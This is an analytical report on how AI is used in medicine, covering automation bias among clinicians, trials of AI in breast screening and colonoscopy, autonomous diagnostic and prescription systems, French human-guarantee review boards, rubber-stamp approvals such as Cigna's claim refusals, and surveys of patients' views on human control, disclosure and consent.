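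This is the best result so far for a remedy aimed at planted errors, but it may not carry over fully to real ones. The lights came from the average judgement of three other language models, which can easily spot an error that a researcher has inserted into ChatGPT's answer but are less likely to spot one that ChatGPT made itself, if they would have made it too. The doctors were therefore getting a second opinion from other machines, and the trial cannot separate its benefit from that of the general accuracy figure. A plain probability is not enough either, because the chest X-ray program gave one for every disease and its uncertain predictions still made the radiologists worse.

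Another popular proposal is to have doctors commit to an answer before they see the AI's. The dermatologists did this and still abandoned more than a third of their right answers when CORA contradicted them. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who answered first scored slightly lower overall than those who saw the AI first, though the difference could be due to chance. Those who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The trial had no planted errors, so it cannot show whether answering first protects doctors from bad recommendations, which is the purpose of the proposal.

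In the experiment, clinicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chat with the case. Unexpectedly, the AI's analysis then tended to follow those answers, despite instructions to analyse the case separately. The AI could thus repeat a doctor's mistake back as a second opinion. Hospitals that have doctors answer first should keep the doctor's answer from the AI until it has produced its own.

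### Splitting cases between doctor and AI

If doctors are bad at combining AI predictions with their own judgement, a hospital could stop asking them to do so. Agarwal and colleagues used their results to calculate who should handle each case, given the AI's prediction and the cost of radiologists' time. For most patients, the best choice was either the radiologist alone or the AI alone. They assigned few cases to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. If radiologists learned to combine the information correctly, many more patients would benefit from having both.

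The calculation assumes that a human reader matters only for the accuracy of predictions. French law, as HAS and CNIL interpret it, also would not let the AI decide alone.

A hospital could still lawfully adopt part of the idea by requiring a doctor to read every film and showing her the program's result only when its confidence is high. The chest X-ray experiment suggests that this would keep the helpful advice and remove much of the harmful advice. No trial has tested this approach, and doctors would soon learn that a missing result means low confidence. They would then know that the film was difficult, but they would at least read it without being influenced by the program's guess.

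## AI in use: screening programmes, autonomous systems and complaints

Breast screening programmes already divide mammograms between radiologists and software, and have tried this on hundreds of thousands of women. In many European programmes, two radiologists examine every mammogram independently (double reading). If they judge an image suspicious, either separately or after discussing it, the programme recalls the woman for more tests. Only about six in a thousand women screened turn out to have cancer, so radiologists, who are in short supply, spend most of their time on normal images.

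### One radiologist instead of two

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, a program gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist read the mammograms with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. About 90% of examinations went to a single radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

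Because of that split, the average number of readings per woman fell from two to about 1.1 (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2). That is a 45% reduction, close to the 44% the trial measured. As long as one radiologist reads every mammogram, the reduction cannot exceed 50%.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading. Among the first 80,033 participants, those using AI recalled slightly more women (2.2% against 2.0%), but 1.5% of women in each group were recalled without having cancer.

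Finding more cancers is not always beneficial, because some grow too slowly ever to cause harm; detecting these is called overdiagnosis. MASAI's main measure was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are found between a normal screening result and the next appointment and tend to be more aggressive. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in January 2026, gives the final rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the corresponding counts as 82 and 93 cases.

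The trial set out to show that the AI arrangement was at most 20% worse on this measure. It narrowly met that criterion: the best estimate is 12% better, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% better to 18% worse. The trial was too small to show that AI reduces interval cancers, as its authors acknowledge in a passage quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2026). The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), though these counts are only descriptive.

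In the MASAI trial, radiologists using AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, and interval cancers fell by about 0.2 per 1,000, so roughly seven extra cancers were found for each interval cancer avoided. Some of the other six would presumably have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier may help. Others may be cases of overdiagnosis. MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so nobody yet knows how many fall into each group.

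MASAI compared one radiologist who had AI with two who did not, so it cannot separate the effect of losing the second reader from the help that the AI's marks gave the first. It also did not test a programme in which no one reads the images. The remaining radiologist matters more than before. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a small eye-tracking experiment with ten British readers. Working unaided, they typically found 71% of the cancers that an AI system had missed, but only 39% when they could see its prompts. The test set contained far more AI errors than a real programme would. MASAI's totals already include any such misses by its own readers, and were still no worse than those of double reading.

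According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have started to use the method, and women notice no difference at their appointments. They will therefore learn about the change only if somebody tells them.

### Two radiologists and a safety net

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women at 12 sites in which two radiologists still read each examination. The 119 radiologists chose for each examination whether to use a viewer with AI, so assignment was not random. For most women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used it.

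The program tagged nearly 60% of mammograms in the AI group as normal before the radiologist opened them. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it displayed an alert and marked the suspicious region only if the radiologist had first judged the mammogram normal. This alert puts into practice the proposal that doctors decide before they see the AI's answer. Radiologists saw it 2,233 times and changed their minds 1,077 times, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Only later cancers will show whether they were right to reject the other alerts.

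After statistical adjustment for the radiologists' choices, screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the comparison group. The AI group also had slightly fewer recalls (37.4 against 38.3 per 1,000). More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. The sites informed women that they used AI, and the ethics committee waived individual consent.

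PRAIM also provides figures on the human check that French authorities want to keep. The program tagged 154,891 mammograms in the AI group as normal, and radiologists read them anyway. They sent 8,032 to a joint discussion, recalled 1,905 women and found cancer in 20. That is one cancer for every 7,745 mammograms, with about 94 needless recalls for each cancer found. Radiologists spent 39 seconds on average reading a mammogram with this tag, so one radiologist would need about 84 hours to find one such cancer, and double reading would take twice as long. The women whose cancers were found would consider that time well spent, but a programme that cannot recruit enough radiologists might find more cancers by using it elsewhere.

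The human check may also be weaker than it could be. In the comparison group, the program also analysed the mammograms but hid its results from the radiologists. They found 25 cancers among the 107,164 mammograms it considered normal, or 23 per 100,000, against 13 per 100,000 in the AI group. If the women in the two groups were otherwise alike, the "normal" tag would be leading radiologists to overlook almost half of the cancers they could have found after the program missed them, which would be automation bias in daily work. The evidence is thin, since it rests on 45 cancers and on groups that the radiologists formed themselves. Radiologists also recalled about the same share of these women in both groups, which counts against the idea that they were skimming.

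### Mammograms that nobody reads

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms that the program tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group, with 15% fewer recalls and 57% less reading work. The calculation subtracts the cancers that radiologists found despite the tag, but it cannot account for cancers that both the program and the radiologists missed. Several members of the team work for Vara, the program's maker.

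*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a Spanish trial that applied two strategies in parallel to the mammograms of 31,301 women. One was ordinary double reading. In the other, AI alone cleared the low-risk mammograms, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The second strategy reduced the radiologists' work by 63.6% and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. It also raised recalls by 14.8%, more than the trial's criterion allowed. Recalls and detection stayed stable where the clinics used tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that builds a layered image.

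| Study | Who reads | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Recalls | Radiologists' work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | One radiologist with AI for about 90%, two for the rest | 6.4 (5.0 without AI) | 2.2% (2.0%) in the first 80,033 women | 44% less |
| PRAIM, Germany | Two radiologists, at least one with AI | 6.7 (5.7) | 3.7% (3.8%) | Total saving not measured |
| Spanish trial | AI alone for low-risk images, two radiologists with AI for the rest | 7.3 (6.3) | 14.8% higher | 64% less |

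The effect on recalls evidently depends on the program's thresholds and the radiologists' habits. In Denmark, recalls fell by about a fifth, and *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that the number of cancers found rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000.

Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, reached a similar result by replacing one of the two radiologists with AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist with AI detected about 4% more cancers than two radiologists. It also reports that AI alone detected 2% fewer, a difference within the trial's margin. Here too, radiologists had read the same mammograms.

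No woman in these trials received an all-clear from software alone. The Spanish women were protected by full double reading, which a programme would remove if it adopted the AI strategy to save work. The Spanish strategy is incompatible with the way HAS and CNIL read French law, but MASAI's arrangement is compatible because a professional still sees every image.

### Doctors who have grown used to AI

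Studies of a few months provide little evidence of how years of working with AI affect readers. The first direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI programs can highlight possible growths on the screen. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, one of the trials in *Augmentation or erosion?*, such programs raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

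In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied how doctors perform when the program is off. Using records from four Polish centres that had introduced such a program, they compared colonoscopies done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The confidence interval for this drop of six percentage points runs from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

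Other explanations remain possible because the researchers compared two periods rather than two randomly chosen groups of doctors. The patients may have differed, or the season may have mattered. Venet Osmani, a specialist in clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out when the study appeared that the centres had become much busier. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI, and tired doctors may have found less. Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose skill within three months.

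After the program was introduced, doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of patients whose colonoscopies used AI and 22.4% of those whose colonoscopies didn't, both below the 28.4% found before. Doctors could have lost skill that the program only partly made up for, but a heavier workload or healthier patients could also have lowered both figures. We can't tell from the study which explanation is right. A better study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the program for a year or more and test all of them without it at intervals.

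If the decline is real, it weakens the human check gradually and without obvious signs. A hospital would appoint a doctor to supervise the program because she can find what it misses, but she would become less able to do so as she used it. Hospitals can at least watch for this by regularly having doctors work with the program switched off, which provides the figures that would reveal a decline.

### Systems that act without a clinician

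#### Diabetic eye screening

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so people with diabetes need regular eye checks, which many miss. In 2018 the American regulator authorised IDx-DR, the first device to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the images. Staff at an ordinary medical practice photograph the patient's eyes. The system then advises referral to an eye specialist or a new test in 12 months, or reports that the photographs are not good enough.

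In the 900-participant trial that led to its authorisation, the system correctly identified 87.2% of people with more than mild disease and 90.7% of those without it. If 100 of 1,000 patients had more than mild disease, it would refer 87 of them, miss 13, and needlessly refer 84 others. An eye specialist examines everyone the system refers and corrects the needless referrals, but nobody reviews the 13 missed cases.

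This approach is the reverse of the Californian rule for insurers, which requires a human only for decisions against the patient. It is defensible mainly because the disease usually advances slowly and the patient is tested again a year later. Without the AI test, patients also often go unexamined. In a 2024 trial with 164 young people with diabetes, everyone offered an immediate AI test completed it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist had an examination within six months. At those rates, an AI system that misses 13% of cases still finds far more disease than referral to a specialist.

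Neither condition holds for the man with the painful wrist. His fracture may heal badly within weeks, and he has no further appointment where someone would find it.

#### Normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, a program from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received its European CE mark in 2022. It writes the final report on chest X-rays that it classifies as normal with high confidence, and leaves all others to a radiologist. Oxipit has each hospital start by testing the program on old images and having radiologists check its reports for a period.

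Plesner and colleagues tested it in 2023 on the X-rays of 1,529 patients from Danish hospitals. It flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal images, including all but one of the 617 with critical findings. In their original reports, the radiologists had identified only about 72% of the abnormal images. But the program cleared just 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, so hospitals could have handed over about 8% of their chest X-rays to it.

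These figures also show why a high detection rate is a poor measure of how far a patient can rely on an all-clear. The program would have cleared 130 images, 120 normal and 10 abnormal, so about one cleared patient in 13 had something wrong, though rarely anything critical. The proportion is this high because the hospitals had so many ill patients. In a group of healthy job applicants, the same program would make far fewer such errors per cleared image. A legislature that permitted autonomous reporting would therefore need to specify which patients it covers as well as which program.

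The test was retrospective, so no patient's care depended on the program. The program has a CE mark, but that does not settle whether French hospitals may use it without a radiologist. HAS and CNIL's reading of the law implies that they may not.

#### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah allowed the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions by AI under a temporary exemption from state rules. The patient answers questions, and the system checks the existing prescription and sends the renewal to a pharmacy. The pilot covers about 190 common medicines for chronic conditions. It excludes opioids, stimulants for attention disorders and injected drugs, and a clinician must have written the original prescription. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicines before they take effect. After that, the system can act alone but must pass uncertain cases to a doctor.

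A check of 250 cases can reveal common errors but easily miss rare ones. If doctors reviewed 250 renewals and found no dangerous errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of cases. At that rate, 10,000 renewals would include about 120 dangerous errors. The first 250 patients may also be unusually straightforward.

At the launch, Doctronic's main evidence was a comparison of 500 urgent-care cases, in which its treatment plans agreed with those of clinicians 99.2% of the time. Renewing a prescription is a different task, where the hard part is noticing that something has changed, such as a pregnancy, a new medicine or failing kidneys. Clinicians can also be wrong, so agreeing with them doesn't prove that a treatment plan is right. To judge the pilot, Utah would need to know how many patients were harmed after a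 renewal, and how many went without their medicine because they couldn't reach a doctor.

The pilot has one advantage over most medical AI on consent, because patients choose to use the service, and those who have a doctor can ask the doctor for the renewal instead.

### Boards that review cases afterwards

The French human-guarantee boards review a selection of past decisions and do not intervene in individual ones. Suppliers of an AI system, professionals who use it and patient representatives reread files together and judge the algorithm's decisions or advice. On 1 February 2023, Ethik-IA and the Paris hospital group AP-HP launched a label for organisations that follow this method. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Lancement du premier label européen de conformité en garantie humaine de l'IA* (2023) counted eleven pilot projects, in fields including drug safety monitoring and dental health.

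The best argument for such boards is that doctors treating individual patients cannot see some failures. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a program for predicting sepsis that hundreds of American hospitals had installed before it was independently evaluated. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. The doctors and nurses who worked with it every day saw alerts one at a time, and a single false alert looks like bad luck. Seeing the pattern required comparing thousands of cases, which a board could do if it had access to enough of them.

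France Assos Santé's *L'intelligence artificielle au chevet des malades ?* (2024) includes the views of Gérard Perrier, a patient representative from Burgundy who joined one of these boards. He said that the other members accept patient representatives but easily forget them. He wanted more than a symbolic place, and admitted that representatives would have to learn more about AI to deserve it. Hélène Marin, Ethik-IA's executive director, said that the label and a 2024 guide from the French standards body AFNOR both provide for patient representatives. Gruson adds that since October 2020 HAS has included the human guarantee in the self-assessment form for AI devices whose makers seek public reimbursement, which gives suppliers a commercial reason to set up a board.

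Neither Ethik-IA nor AP-HP appears to have published outcome data, such as how many errors the boards found, how long corrections took, or whether patients did better in hospitals that had a board. The number of pilots and a prize from AFNOR show only that organisations like the method. A hospital could record errors and correction times at almost no cost. Without those figures, nobody can compare a board with the radiologist's check that some people hope it will replace.

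The make-up of the boards also raises concerns about conflicts of interest. It makes sense to include suppliers, who know their systems best and can fix them, but they have an interest in a mild verdict. Ethik-IA both promotes the method and helps to award the label. If the supplier selects the files, a board could meet for years and see only the cases that went well. Having an independent body select the files and publish the results would address most of these concerns.

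### Approval in a few seconds

#### Health Hero

In November 2026 the Union française pour une médecine libre (UFML-S), a French union of self-employed doctors, attacked the British telemedicine company Health Hero in a press release. The bioethics news site Gènéthique reported the press release and summed up the charge in its headline as "the patient becomes a line of code, and the doctor a signature". The union alleged that the company's model has a doctor handle 50 patients an hour with the help of AI, or 72 seconds per patient.

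These are allegations by a union whose members compete with such companies, and the press release is not evidence of what any doctor did. HealthHero describes its product differently, in a text written for clinicians and not in reply to the union. It says its software summarises the patient's medical background, drafts prescriptions and writes up the notes, and the clinician then has only to "review and confirm". The company also offers patients a short form to obtain a prescription without an appointment. On this account, a clinician examines every draft. The description doesn't include how long that takes or how often clinicians change anything.

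A doctor who must see 50 patients an hour has 72 seconds for each, which does not in itself prove rubber-stamping. PRAIM's radiologists spent less time than that on most mammograms, and their measured results were still good. A minute may also be enough to renew a contraceptive for a healthy woman who has completed a good questionnaire, though it would be absurdly short for a new pain in the chest. The safety of the fast channel depends on which patients reach it and whether the doctor can easily take one of them out of it. At 50 patients an hour, every careful conversation lengthens the queue.

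In December 2026, the union also warned that an AI health assistant planned by Doctolib, the French appointment-booking company, could gradually replace doctors (What's Up Doc, *Doctolib lance un assistant IA pour les patients*, 2026). Doctolib intends the assistant to answer patients' questions directly, without a doctor.

#### Missed fractures

Patients' representatives have described cases similar to the wrist case. At a meeting in Corsica in September 2024, recorded by France Assos Santé, they discussed complaints to hospital user committees from patients whose vertebral fractures had gone undiagnosed. These patients had waited a long time for proper care and had suffered intense pain. One speaker said that AI is "apparently" worse at detecting spinal fractures, put its error rate at 5%, and urged radiologists to double-check.

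This account does not establish that AI caused any of the missed diagnoses. The speaker inferred that it did, and radiologists missed vertebral fractures long before they had software. The complaints still matter because the patients evidently could not tell whether a program had read their X-rays, and a committee examining such a complaint cannot tell either unless the hospital has recorded it.

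An experienced representative at one of the meetings asked who signs the imaging report, the radiologist or the AI, and what happens if the patient refuses. The representative did not allege that unreviewed reports were leaving the hospital, but the need to ask suggests that hospitals had explained very little.

The Corsican meeting also discussed why a hospital might want the software. Corsica has one of the lowest numbers of public-sector radiologists in France, and the emergency department in Ajaccio uses a program to help its doctors interpret X-rays. France Assos Santé reports that diagnoses there have become more accurate, but gives no figures. Some participants welcomed the software for that reason. At a workshop in Rennes that December, a participant feared that hospitals short of money and staff would buy such tools to avoid having a human see the patient.

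#### Cigna

The most detailed account of approval without examination concerns the American insurer Cigna. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna used a system to compare claims with the tests and procedures it accepted for each diagnosis. When a claim did not match, the system passed it to a company doctor to refuse. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 such claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former company doctor described to the reporters signing off refusals in batches of 50 without opening the files.

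Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the system only matched codes and used no AI, that it sped up payment for routine procedures, and that the review took place after treatment, so it did not deny anyone care. The last point is true of the treatment under review, but a patient who receives an unexpected bill may well avoid the next test. Whether the system counts as AI makes little difference to the doctor's role. State rules required a doctor's judgement, and each refusal carried a doctor's name, but according to the reporters nobody had exercised any judgement.

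The reporters could argue this because Cigna had recorded how long its doctors took. The complaint against Health Hero is based on a rate per hour, and the Corsican complaints are based on a guess about what had read the X-ray. To show that its own approvals were genuine, a hospital would need to record the program's output, how long the doctor had the file open, and any change the doctor made in each case.

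## Surveys of patients on human control and consent

In surveys, thousands of people have answered questions like those raised at the patients' meetings. The questions cover three wishes: that a doctor should make the decision, that patients should know when AI is in use, and that doctors should ask patients before using it. Large majorities want the first two, but pollsters have rarely asked directly about the third.

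### Who should decide

The largest survey, *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025), collected questionnaires from 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries during 2023. Patients chose who should make a diagnosis if an AI were about as accurate as doctors. About 73% wanted doctor and AI to work together, with the doctor making the final decision, and 7% wanted the doctor alone to decide. Equal authority was the choice of 14%, and 7% gave the AI the final decision. Since the question assumed equal accuracy, most patients either value something besides accuracy in a doctor's decision or did not believe the premise.

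However, people would accept less human control than they prefer. In the same survey, 43% agreed that they would trust a highly accurate AI to make a vital decision for them. ActuIA's *The French and AI in Healthcare* also reports that, in a March 2025 poll of French adults for Galeon, a company that sells hospital software, 30% would accept an operation performed by AI alone, while 40% insisted on a doctor's presence. Support for human control will therefore be much higher in polls about what people prefer than in polls about what they would accept.

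Patients' support for AI also varies with the task. Busch and colleagues found that 68% liked the idea of certified software as a second opinion for doctors, 59% liked it for analysing X-rays and 55% for diagnosing cancer. In *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence*, a 2024 survey of 1,534 people at a clinic for breast symptoms, 61% agreed to have a radiologist and AI read their mammogram, but 67% objected to AI as the only reader. Two-thirds would prefer a radiologist's review even if AI proved more accurate. The experiments on clinicians show that a second look does not always help, though some of these patients may assume that it does.

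The effect of illness on these views is less clear. Among the patients surveyed by Busch and colleagues, 56% of those in very poor health had a negative view of medical AI, compared with 7% of those in very good health. This could suggest that people want more human control once the decision concerns them personally. But only 199 of the patients were in very poor health, and a German experiment with 3,030 people found roughly the opposite. In Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025), *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care*, people who rated their health as worse than average were less critical of AI that decides alone. The German sample came from the general population and the other from hospitals, so both results may be right, but neither supports claims about sick people in general.

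France has less detailed figures. Ipsos' *Baromètre santé connectée* (2025) surveyed 1,000 adults online in October 2025. On average, they rated their trust in AI for learning about their own health at 4.8 out of 10. If they or a relative had a chronic illness, 29% said they would use an AI app that gives advice on symptoms day and night, and 32% said they would want only direct contact with their doctor. The share who used generative AI for their health had risen from 9% in February 2024 to 19%.

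### Being told

In June 2026, 72% of 3,488 American adults considered it extremely or very important that a doctor or other provider tell them about any use of AI in their care, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026). Fewer wanted to know about AI when its task was further from medical decisions: about 81% for analysing scans or making a diagnosis, 72% for taking notes, 64% for ordering prescription refills and 56% for scheduling appointments. Only a third considered notice unnecessary for scheduling.

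It is easy to say yes to such a question, so the figures could reflect only politeness towards an idea that sounds good. An earlier survey provides a partial check. In 2023, Platt, Nong and colleagues showed 2,021 American adults a video about medical AI and asked how true it was that notification mattered to them (*Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, 2024). Nearly 63% chose "very true", and 5% "not at all true". The average answer was 3.39 on a four-point scale. A previous study had used the same scale to ask about notification when others use people's health information or tissue samples, and the averages were 3.15 and 3.13. People evidently want notice of AI modestly more than they want notice in general.

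The French results are similar. Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that 80% of respondents in the Galeon poll considered it important to know when AI plays a part in their care. About half found it reassuring that a doctor might use AI to refine a diagnosis or propose a treatment, so at least some of those who wanted to know about AI also approved of its use. However, 41% of women and 27% of men were worried.

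In Pew's survey, 85% of White Americans and 65% of Black Americans wanted notice of AI use in scans. This is surprising if notice is meant to protect those with most reason to distrust medicine. One possible explanation is that notice is of little use to people who doubt that the hospital would listen to their objection. *Patients' Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence* (Nong and Platt, 2025) provides some support for this. In a survey of 2,039 American adults, apparently the same one that produced the notification figures, 66% had low trust in their health system to use AI responsibly. People who had experienced discrimination in care were less trusting, and those with high general trust in the health system had about four times the odds of trusting it with AI.

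Knowing more about AI made no detectable difference to that trust, although Nong and Platt measured knowledge with a single true-or-false question. Busch and colleagues found that 83% of self-described AI experts took a positive view of medical AI, compared with 38% of patients who had never heard of it. But Busch and colleagues asked about the technology, while Nong and Platt asked about the institution that uses it. Teaching patients about AI might improve their opinion of the software without changing their opinion of the hospital.

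### Being asked

Of the large surveys, Pew's comes closest to measuring views on consent. It found that 63% of Americans wanted more say over whether AI is used in their care, and 21% were comfortable with the say they had. Just over half thought they had little or no say.

Advocates of consent often cite figures like this, but "more say" could mean a signature, a chance to object, or a doctor who asks what the patient thinks. Pew did not ask respondents to choose between these or tell them that a separate consent procedure would take time from the appointment. The evidence for a right to refuse is firmer when AI software records consultations. *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations*, a 2026 study, found that some people opposed such software under any circumstances, so only the right to refuse would satisfy them. It recommends giving patients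 a real opportunity to say no.

### Trading accuracy against a doctor

Choice experiments make people trade off accuracy, a doctor's involvement and full information, whereas ordinary surveys let them ask for all three at once. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 American adults to imagine a worrying rash that an AI diagnoses from a photograph. Each person saw six pairs of visits, with features drawn at random, and chose one visit from each pair. Comparing how often people chose visits with and without a feature gives its average effect.

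| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 points |
| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
| AI trained on representative data | No information on the data | +11.9 |
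| Approval by the American regulator | No approval | +11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known hospital group | No certification | +11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | +7.8 |

People chose half of all the visits, so an effect of 18.4 points means they chose about 59% of visits with a clinician and 41% of those without one.

Bracic and colleagues conclude that the AI's performance mattered most. That conclusion depends on their baseline of an AI worse than a general practitioner, which few hospitals would knowingly buy. Moving from an AI as good as a general practitioner to one better than a specialist adds only 13.4 points (32.5 − 19.1), less than a clinician's presence adds. If the two effects can be added together, which the experiment did not test, people would prefer the AI that matches a general practitioner with a clinician present (37.5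 points) to the better AI without one (32.5). The word "present" also doesn't guarantee that the clinician checks anything.

Accuracy carried more weight in the German experiment. Kühne and colleagues described hospital AI systems with randomly varied features and asked people to rate their opposition from 1 to 7. For diagnosis, opposition was 0.41 points higher when the AI decided independently than when it worked with doctors who made the decision. Opposition was 0.70 points lower when the AI made fewer wrong decisions than doctors rather than as many. Assuming again that the effects add up, people would prefer an AI that is more accurate than doctors and decides alone to one that is as accurate as doctors and leaves the decision to them.

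Kühne and colleagues describe a Danish choice experiment by Ploug and others in which about 1,000 participants chose between hospitals. Participants cared most that physicians were ultimately responsible for diagnosis and treatment planning, more than whether the system was explainable or had been tested for discrimination. The three experiments use different scenarios and levels of accuracy, so they don't give a consistent estimate of how much lower the error rate would have to be for patients to give up a doctor's involvement.

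Another German result concerns the human guarantee in its broad sense. Opposition was 0.86 points higher when doctors could not trace the AI's decisions and nobody monitored it than when there was full traceability and constant monitoring. With partial traceability and monitoring "from time to time", it was only 0.18 points higher. The public may care more about having some supervision than about having it constantly. However, the wording combined monitoring with traceability, so we cannot tell which of the two people wanted.

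### The same advice under different labels

Labelling experiments keep the advice constant and change only its supposed source. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people answers to questions about stopping smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. ChatGPT drafted every answer and a physician edited it. Participants read that the author was a doctor, an AI, or an AI whose work a doctor had revised.

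Participants rated the answers as less reliable and less empathetic when the label named AI, either alone or with a doctor as reviewer. In the second of the two experiments, with 1,230 British adults, they were also less willing to follow the advice. The effects were fairly small, around a quarter to a third of the usual spread between people's ratings. Adding a doctor to the label did not improve ratings of reliability or empathy.

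This is awkward for the draft French guide, because its model sentence names both the system and the doctor, much like the mixed label. Patients who have met the doctor may react better than people reading advice from an anonymous doctor, but the experiment gives no reason to assume so.

Doctors can lose trust even by mentioning AI that makes no medical decisions. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) showed 1,276 American adults advertisements for family doctors. On a five-point scale, willingness to make an appointment averaged 3.61 when the advertisement did not mention AI, 3.32 when it mentioned AI used for administration and 3.16 when it mentioned AI used for diagnosis. Chen and Cui, in an experiment with 1,762 Americans summarised in *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, also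 found that people trusted a doctor less and were less inclined to seek care when the description mentioned AI assistance.

Most people say they want to know when AI is used in their care, but knowing makes some of them discount equally good advice. A patient who ignores sound advice because it is labelled as AI may come to harm. If the doctor stays silent about the AI to prevent this, the patient loses information he considers important and the chance to question a result that may be wrong.

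Part of the problem is that disclosure is voluntary. A doctor who advertises their use of AI loses appointments to a competitor who uses the same software without saying so. Requiring both to disclose it would remove the competitor's advantage, although trust in all doctors might then fall a little. The experiments by Reis and colleagues had no group that learned about the AI only afterwards, so they cannot show whether silence preserves trust or only delays its loss.

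The doctor's explanation of advice may matter more than whether the advice is labelled as coming from AI. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a 2026 experiment, people found advice somewhat more credible from a nurse than from AI, but its source mattered less than whether it seemed intuitive. "No fracture" is counterintuitive to a man whose wrist hurts, so explaining the finding would probably do more for his trust than reassuring him about the software.

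### How many patients refuse

Very few women have refused AI in breast screening studies. In the Scottish study GEMINI, 93 of 17,421 women (0.5%) opted out (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports 43 refusals in a London study that included about 9,300 mammograms, a similar rate.

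These women had little reason to refuse, because everyone in GEMINI still had the usual reading by two people and the AI could only prompt a further human review. That review found 11 more cancers. The women also had to act to refuse, so some may have agreed by doing nothing.

The figures therefore provide little evidence about screening in which nobody reads the images that software has cleared. Suppose a programme cleared 100,000 mammograms and let women ask for a human reader. If 0.5% asked, one radiologist working at the 39 seconds per image recorded in Germany would need between five and six hours. If 67% asked, which is the share of breast clinic patients who objected to AI as sole reader, the radiologist would need more than 700 hours. The actual share who would ask presumably lies between these, and only a trial that offers the choice could narrow the range.

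Patients more often refuse software that records consultations. *Ambient AI in primary care* reports on 1,003 British general practitioners surveyed in August 2025, of whom 141 used such software. Only 63% of these users routinely sought consent, and they reported that at most 10% of patients declined. Doctors can keep the refusal rate low by choosing whom to ask. In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, some doctors admitted that they did not introduce the software in certain consultations.

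Patients' agreement also depends on what they are told. Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, surveyed 103 patients of a New York hospital group who had experience of AI note-taking. When given a brief explanation, 82% agreed to it, compared with 55% when given details of the AI's features, data storage and the companies involved. The sample was small, paid and mostly university-educated, but the drop is hard to dismiss. A hospital that reports high agreement should also publish what it told patients.

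The same patients' comfort with software depended on its task. About 63% were comfortable with software that writes routine notes, 43% with software that helps to reason about treatment and 30% with software that helps to diagnose. During a recorded visit, half would censor what they said about illegal activity, and 35% what they said about mental health. Some patients may therefore agree to be recorded but withhold information the doctor needs, and a count of refusals would not include them.

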